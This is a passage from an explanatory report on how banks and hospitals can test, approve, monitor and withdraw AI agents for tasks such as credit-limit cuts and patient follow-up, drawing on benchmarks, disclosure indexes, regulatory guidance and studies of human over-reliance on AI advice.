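*PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports results by demographic group for agents that talk to patients, and found small but consistent gaps, including lower safety scores for middle-aged and older patients and lower helpfulness scores for transgender patients. Choosing a different language model did not remove these gaps. The patients were synthetic and language models did the scoring, so some of the gaps may come from the graders. The benchmark shows that developers could publish subgroup results without exposing anyone's medical records.

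In finance, *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) proposes checking a recommendation before calculating its return. Fixed scenarios test whether the recommended action is allowed, supported by evidence, stable and reproducible, and the decision records can also serve as an audit trail. Passing such checks doesn't make the advice good. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes another test in which models that followed every rule still suffered large losses under market stress.

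*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on the work of financial auditors. The agents were much faster than people, but they wrote in sentence fragments and formatted their work badly, so reviewers had to work harder to understand it. A bank that measured only how quickly the agent finished a document would overestimate how much work it saved.

Benchmarks that repeat runs usually test only whether an agent's results are stable today. Han distinguishes this from recreating a past decision. A buyer may also be unable to repeat the benchmark itself. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older AI benchmarks. None of the agent papers reported the cost of testing. None fully specified the test software either, mainly because they linked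 to versions that could later change. The audit was a small pilot, but its findings are a good reason for a bank to run its own tests rather than rely on a published score.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, without testing the products. It looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

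Companies disclosed the least about enterprise agents, with information missing for 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat agents. A blank entry does not prove that nobody did the test, because a vendor may give a bank more information under a confidentiality agreement. The bank's customers and outside researchers still couldn't see that information. Staufer and colleagues asked all the companies to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

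Ten of the 30 agents showed users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise products, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. Auditors also need a complete copy of the trace that the bank can export and keep, so displaying it on a screen is not enough. Traces from different vendors can also be hard to combine. Hsu and colleagues write that existing security and governance tools each use their own data format, and that many institutions struggle to say consistently which agents they use and what those agents may do.

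Disclosure varies widely between products. Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety entries. OpenAI published a document on its tests of ChatGPT Agent, which covered fairness, invented facts and misuse. Those tests are useful, but a bank can't use them to determine whether the agent's credit-limit cuts hurt one group of its customers more than others.

The third, HubSpot's Breeze, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot lists compliance with security and privacy standards, including HIPAA, and reports that an outside company tested its defences against hackers, but gives no methods or results. Such standards help a buyer judge how a vendor protects data, but not whether an analysis is correct or fair. Breeze also selects its language model automatically, which would make it harder for a bank to reproduce old decisions. Nine of the 30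 agents let customers choose between model providers, but the chosen model may still change.

The index is almost a year old, so vendors may have filled some of these gaps. A buyer should still get commitments on model versions, retirement notice and record retention in the contract, because an update could remove a feature the product has today.

### The gap for each property

The table compares some of the most demanding rules and proposals with what a buyer can generally expect from a product's default settings. Some requirements apply to only one sector, and some are not yet in force.

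| Property | Demanding rule or proposal | What a default agent supplies | What the bank or hospital must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | EU AI Act: examine data for bias and act on it, from December 2027 for credit. FDA proposal: test performance by subgroup | At most, the vendor's general fairness tests | A chosen measure, group data and tests on its own customers or patients |
| Explainability | US Regulation B: give the specific, principal reasons for refusing or reducing credit. EU data-protection law: explain how an automated decision actually used the person's data | A readable account that may leave out what influenced the result | Reasons calculated from a fixed model, or tests showing that the agent's stated reasons are true |
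| Reproducibility | UK SS1/23: document a model well enough for an expert to replicate its results. Draft EU Annex 22: identical outputs in critical medicine manufacturing | Often the code, but no assurance that a new run will agree | Saved data, code, software and fitted models, plus repeated runs |
| Auditability | EU AI Act: automatic logs, kept for at least six months. SEC rules: some broker-dealer records kept for six years, with safeguards against undetected changes | A detailed trace in some products, often with unclear export and retention | A complete protected log, linked to approvals and the policies in force |

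Fairness is probably the hardest gap for vendors to close, because they do not know the buyer's customers or which fairness measure the buyer should use. Vendors could do much more about auditability by letting customers export complete traces in a common format.

### Should agents only have to match human analysts?

A bank might object that these standards are unfair and that an agent should be good enough if it does no worse than the bank's current staff. Human analysts also forget why they excluded a group of customers, leave scripts undocumented and, as the many-analyst studies found, reach different conclusions from the same data.

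Clinicians sometimes disagree with one another. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, pairs of clinicians reviewed 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a hospital should not reject an agent just because the agent sometimes disagrees with one expert. A fairer test would be whether the agent disagrees with clinicians more often than they disagree with one another.

The objection is weaker for record-keeping. Software can easily log every query an agent makes, whereas an analyst would have to stop work to write each one down. Poor human records therefore don't justify poor records from an agent. A bank also can't assume that agents match people on quality, as the skin-lesion experiment showed for an older generation of agents. An agent's mistakes can also spread further, because a bank may use the same agent in 20 departments that previously relied on different analysts.

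Rules differ on whether an AI system can be judged by comparison with people. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that a manufacturer could compare a device with a median clinician, so human performance may become an accepted standard for some medical tools. Under US credit law, a lender cannot excuse a false reason for a credit decision by showing that its staff also used to give false ones. The AI Act will require logs from a high-risk AI system that it does not require from an analyst doing the same work by hand.

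The comparison should be most persuasive to US bank examiners, who have no fixed standard for how consistent an agent must be. To make it convincingly, a bank would have to give its analysts and its agent the same tasks, then measure how often the analysts' results agree with one another, how often the agent's do, and how much of the work an outsider can reconstruct in each case.

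## How can an agent be built and approved to meet the requirements?

For a monthly task, such as listing accounts for a credit cut, the easiest agent for a bank to approve is one that drafts an analysis for people to freeze and test. Letting an agent work live or decide case by case gives the bank some more flexibility, but requires more evidence for each result. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a computer, so human review helps less than it seems to.

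### Three designs

In the first design, the agent explores the data, compares methods and writes a script. People review the script, freeze it with its fitted model and test it. The bank then runs the script without the language model. This makes reproducibility much easier, because the same data always give the same list. It also helps with auditability and fairness, because there is only one method to inspect and test. Explainability is easier too if the bank asks for a readable scorecard. However, the frozen script cannot adapt to a new kind of customer or a change in the data, and every improvement needs a new approval.

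In the second design, the agent runs live but must use fixed, tested tools for every calculation. One tool might fetch a customer's balances and another compute the risk score. UpDoc, the insulin app, works much like this. Decisions are easier to explain because the reasons come from the scoring tool, and easier to audit because each tool can log its own calls. The agent can answer new questions quickly, but only with methods already built into its tools.

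Tools only partly improve reproducibility. A tool returns the same number for the same input, but the agent still chooses which tool to call and which accounts to pass to it. In Khatchadourian's tests, even agents that usually reached the same decision often took different steps. A bank can reduce this variation by building more of the choices, such as which accounts are eligible for a cut, into the tools.

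In the third design, the agent reads each customer's file and decides. It keeps almost all of its capability, and can consider a letter explaining that a customer lost one job and has started another. This design makes none of the four properties easier to achieve, though a full trace keeps everything about one decision in one place. The bank has to test the agent's stated reasons, rerun its decisions to see how often they change, and repeat the fairness tests whenever the language model changes.

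The design does not determine how much authority the agent has. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) spectrum, along which people move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries and overseeing results. A frozen script that changes credit limits overnight has more authority than a case-by-case agent whose notes an officer can ignore. The first design suits the monthly list, and the third might suit customers' appeals, where letters matter and an officer can make the decision.

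### Authority that depends on evidence

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han argues that an institution should delegate only as much authority to an agent as its retained evidence can support, and calls any shortfall in evidence the "Verifiability Gap". A bank can close the gap by restricting what the agent may do, keeping more faithful records of what drove each decision, or saving the model, data and settings needed to rerun it. If a vendor will not release what is needed for a rerun, the bank should delegate less or run a model on its own computers.

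Under this proposal, the bank must reapprove the agent whenever something material changes, rather than wait for an annual review. Material changes include changes to the language model, the arrangement of agents or the settings a vendor allows.

Han's experiments with model updates support this, and so does a test of longer chains of agents on 32 real credit applications. With ten agents, a small language model gave its most common decision for each applicant 62% of the time. The figure rose to 76% with 30 agents, but the longer chains also increasingly gave every applicant the same answer. At 50 agents, the model refused 30 of the 32 applicants, while a somewhat larger model referred 30 of them for further review. A bank that adds agents to check one another's work should therefore test the whole chain again.

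Both models were far smaller than those in leading products, so these figures do not predict how a current agent would behave. The experiments show that the problem exists, but Han did not test whether banks that follow the proposal make fewer mistakes or satisfy examiners more easily.

It is also hard to say which changes are material. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, as Han's refitted credit model showed. A bank could rerun a fixed set of past cases after every change and require a full new approval if the number of changed decisions reaches a limit set beforehand.

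### Taking the credit-limit agent through approval

Suppose a bank chooses the first design. It has records of 500,000 card accounts from a period when it left credit limits unchanged, and 5% of the customers later defaulted. All the figures in this example are invented.

The bank starts by writing down the agent's purpose. The agent may propose a scorecard with no more than ten variables, but may not change limits or contact customers. It may not use race, sex, age or where people shop, or treat a blank income field as a sign of risk. The bank removes the prohibited columns from the agent's copy of the data, because an instruction alone might not stop the agent from using them. The agent could still infer some of this information from other columns. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, US examiners have asked banks whether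 AI systems can access or infer data beyond their authorised limits.

Before the agent starts, a validator locks away two test sets of 100,000 accounts each. Each set has 5,000 defaulters and 95,000 reliable payers. The bank needs the second set because the first is no longer a fair test once the team has used its results to change the scorecard. The validator also holds the estimated group data, which the agent never receives.

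The agent then builds a scorecard ten times from scratch, using the other 300,000 accounts. The bank compares the resulting lists and freezes one version, using a selection rule it wrote beforehand. If the runs differed too much, the team would have to make the instruction more precise and start again.

| Test | Rule set beforehand | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent runs | Any two lists share at least 90% of their accounts | Lowest overlap 92%: pass | Lowest overlap 94%: pass |
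| Accuracy on sealed accounts | Finds at least 1,800 of 5,000 defaulters | 1,900: pass | 1,840: pass |
| Fairness on sealed accounts | Gap in false-positive rates is at most 1 percentage point | 1.8 points: fail | 0.7 points: pass |
| Faithfulness of reasons | In at least 95% of 500 draft letters, changing the stated factors takes the account off the list | Not reached | 97%: pass |
| Rerun from saved code | Every score matches | Not reached | All match: pass |

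The first version fails on fairness. It lists 1,400 of the 70,000 reliable payers in one group, or 2.0%, and 950 of the 25,000 in the other, or 3.8%. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The bank therefore cannot use the scorecard, even though it is accurate. The bank set the limit beforehand because a manager who wants the list quickly might suggest raising it to two points. The validator finds that the scorecard penalises recent changes of address, and that reliable payers in the second group move more often. The team adds address changes to the prohibited data, and the agent repeats all ten runs.

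On the second sealed set, the new version wrongly lists 2.2% and 2.9% of reliable payers in the two groups. It finds 60 fewer defaulters than the first version did, which is part of the trade-off for the smaller gap. The bank still applies the same scorecard and threshold to everyone, but its lawyers should review the change because the CFPB has objected to balancing outcomes by race. If this version had failed too, the bank would have needed fresh sealed accounts or a different approach.

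Next, the bank tests the reasons in its draft letters by changing the stated factors, much as Han did with a saved credit model. In Han's test, changing any one of three stated factors turned an applicant's refusal into a referral, as expected if the reasons were correct. Someone outside the team then reruns the saved script with the saved model and data on a clean computer.

#### Validation and sign-off

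The validators should be people who did not build the scorecard, and they need to test more than the script. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* quotes the FCA's definition of an AI system, which includes the model, its deployment context, governance, human review, and controls on inputs and outputs. For the credit-limit agent, the validators therefore need to check that the card system changes only approved accounts and that each customer gets the right letter.

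An agent is easier to validate if its design uses a readable scorecard. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms said that their traditional validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. With a readable scorecard, validators can understand how the outputs are produced and also apply these outcome controls.

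The executive responsible for card lending then signs an approval for one version of the script. The approval states which customers it covers, allows at most 5,000 cuts a month and expires after a year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that the UK's rules on senior managers' responsibility do not fully settle what happens when an AI tool behaves unreasonably, but a specific approval at least records what the executive agreed to.

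#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Each month, the bank leaves limits unchanged for a random 5% of the listed accounts as a comparison group. Because defaults take months to appear, it also watches for earlier signs of trouble, such as more missing income entries, more listed accounts or a rise in complaints from any one group.

The bank decides beforehand to withdraw the script if the fairness gap exceeds 1.5 points, the list exceeds 5,000 accounts or a rerun does not match the original run. It then stops new cuts, returns to its previous method and reviews recent cuts.

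Examiners have asked banks whether they can shut AI systems down, according to PYMNTS, and the governor of the Bank of England has called for an AI "kill switch" (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The bank should rehearse a shutdown before launch, because its old method may no longer work if the staff who used it have left.

### What changes for the hospital

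The hospital can follow the same steps for its follow-up agent, but its main fairness measure should be the share of readmitted patients whom the list missed. It also has far fewer cases. Suppose it discharges 1,000 patients a month, 150 return within 30 days, and 30 of those belong to a smaller group. The hospital would need almost two years to collect about 680 readmissions from that group, enough to detect a five-point gap. It could use past records, provided it checked that care had not changed too much since.

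The hospital would struggle to justify withholding calls from a random sample of its highest-risk patients. It can first run the list without showing it to nurses. After launch, it can compare patients just above and just below fortieth place on the list. These patients have similar predicted risks, but not all of them get calls. The comparison would show whether calls help patients near the cutoff, but not whether they help those at highest risk.

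The hospital tests the facts that nurses see beside each patient's name, rather than reasons in a letter. A senior clinician should sign the approval, and nurses need a way to choose patients if the hospital withdraws the agent. If the agent is a medical device, any later change must also fit its change control plan or go through FDA review.

### Results from real deployments

There is little independent evidence about agents in use. In finance, *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, describes live deployments in areas including fraud, insurance and payments. techUK also reports that panellists at one of its events said agentic AI had helped them cut fraud by a third, but without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of that reduction came from the agents. Fraud decisions also differ from credit decisions because a bank often finds out within days whether it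 was right about fraud.

The best evidence from lending concerns an older kind of automation. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied a car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or a fixed algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more and defaulted about 7% less often. This supports using a frozen model for routine decisions, but it doesn't show how well an agent would build such a model.

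In 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The assistant checked clinicians' work during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear improvement in how patients said they felt afterwards. Outside doctors graded a sample of the visits, but OpenAI and Penda ran the study.

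An independent test of a different system shows why hospitals should not rely on a vendor's figures. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a model built by the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 in their own hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and Epic later revised it. A hospital that buys an agent should similarly test it on its own patients before nurses use it.

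### How much does human review help?

Experiments in medicine have found strong over-reliance on wrong advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

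Explanations may not protect clinicians from a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A good model raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which part of an X-ray the biased model had used did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

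Lending experiments had similar results. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict loan defaults using a risk score. The participants could not judge how accurate the score was, and did not rely on it less when it performed badly. They were not loan officers, and nobody in these experiments faced the consequences of a real mistake. But loan officers also have many cases to get through and may rarely see the agent fail, which could make over-reliance worse.

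In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, also questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way of governing AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Their point applies to the credit-limit list, where an officer who looks at one name cannot see that the scorecard treats a whole group worse, but the person responsible for the process can demand a test.

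The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the FSB's June draft guidance as a response to the limits of human review at scale. In the final version in October, the FSB nevertheless asked for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee AI's work, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

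There are good reasons to keep people involved. They may know something the data do not show, such as that a flood closed a town's main employer, and they can hear appeals. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. However, when people were better than the AI at a task, combining them usually improved the result. Only about 2% of UK consumers are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions for them, according to techUK.

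A bank should therefore use reviewers where they are likely to help. Reading all 4,105 accounts on the second scorecard's test list for five minutes each would take one officer about nine weeks. Reading 200 random accounts and the 300 closest to the threshold would take just over a week. The officer could also assess some files before seeing the score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before they accepted AI advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants disliked the designs that worked best.

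The bank can measure how well its review works by adding accounts with known errors to the list. If officers find only half of these errors, the bank should assume that they also miss about half of similar real errors.

### Who can afford this?

Computing is probably a small part of the cost, since running an analysis many times can cost less than $100. People's time costs much more. If approval took 60 working days and a year's monitoring took another 30, at $800 a day (again, invented figures), the first-year cost would be $72,000. That is less than four cents a card for an issuer with two million cards, but $3.60 a card for a bank with 20,000.

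The small bank also gets weaker evidence from the testing it pays for. If one group has 1,900 reliable payers and the scorecard wrongly lists 3% of them, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points even if the bank tests every one. The bank therefore could not reliably enforce a one-point limit on the gap between groups.

The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presented its 12 practices as options and said that smaller, less complex firms might apply only the relevant ones. That reduces their paperwork, but a customer who wrongly loses credit suffers just as much at a small bank as at a large one.

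Many firms buy AI instead of building it. About a third of AI uses in UK finance came from third parties in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Financial Stability Board notes that smaller institutions in some countries are developing credit-scoring tools with AI providers. A vendor can spread the cost of documentation, security tests and general validation across many buyers, but each buyer must pay for its own fairness tests.

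Buying an agent also has drawbacks. At the Bank of England's roundtables, firms said that contract negotiations were slow because AI providers differed in how well they understood financial firms' compliance requirements. Several suggested that the Bank could bring the two sides together to agree minimum standards. Small banks and hospitals would benefit most from shared standards because they have the least power to negotiate terms. Some firms at the roundtables also warned that switching providers could become harder once agents were part of a firm's core processes.

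Small banks and hospitals could also share the testing. Ten banks could hire one validator and, if privacy law allowed, pool their records into a sealed test set large enough to compare groups. Hospitals could do the same through a regional network. Each institution would still need to check the tool on its own data, because a pooled result can hide a failure at one member.

If even shared testing costs too much, a small bank can use a simple rule that its staff can explain and check, such as reviewing every account that has missed two payments. The rule would miss more future defaulters than a good scorecard, and the bank would still have to check whether the rule treated groups fairly. But for a few hundred accounts a month, the extra losses may be smaller than the cost of approving an agent.
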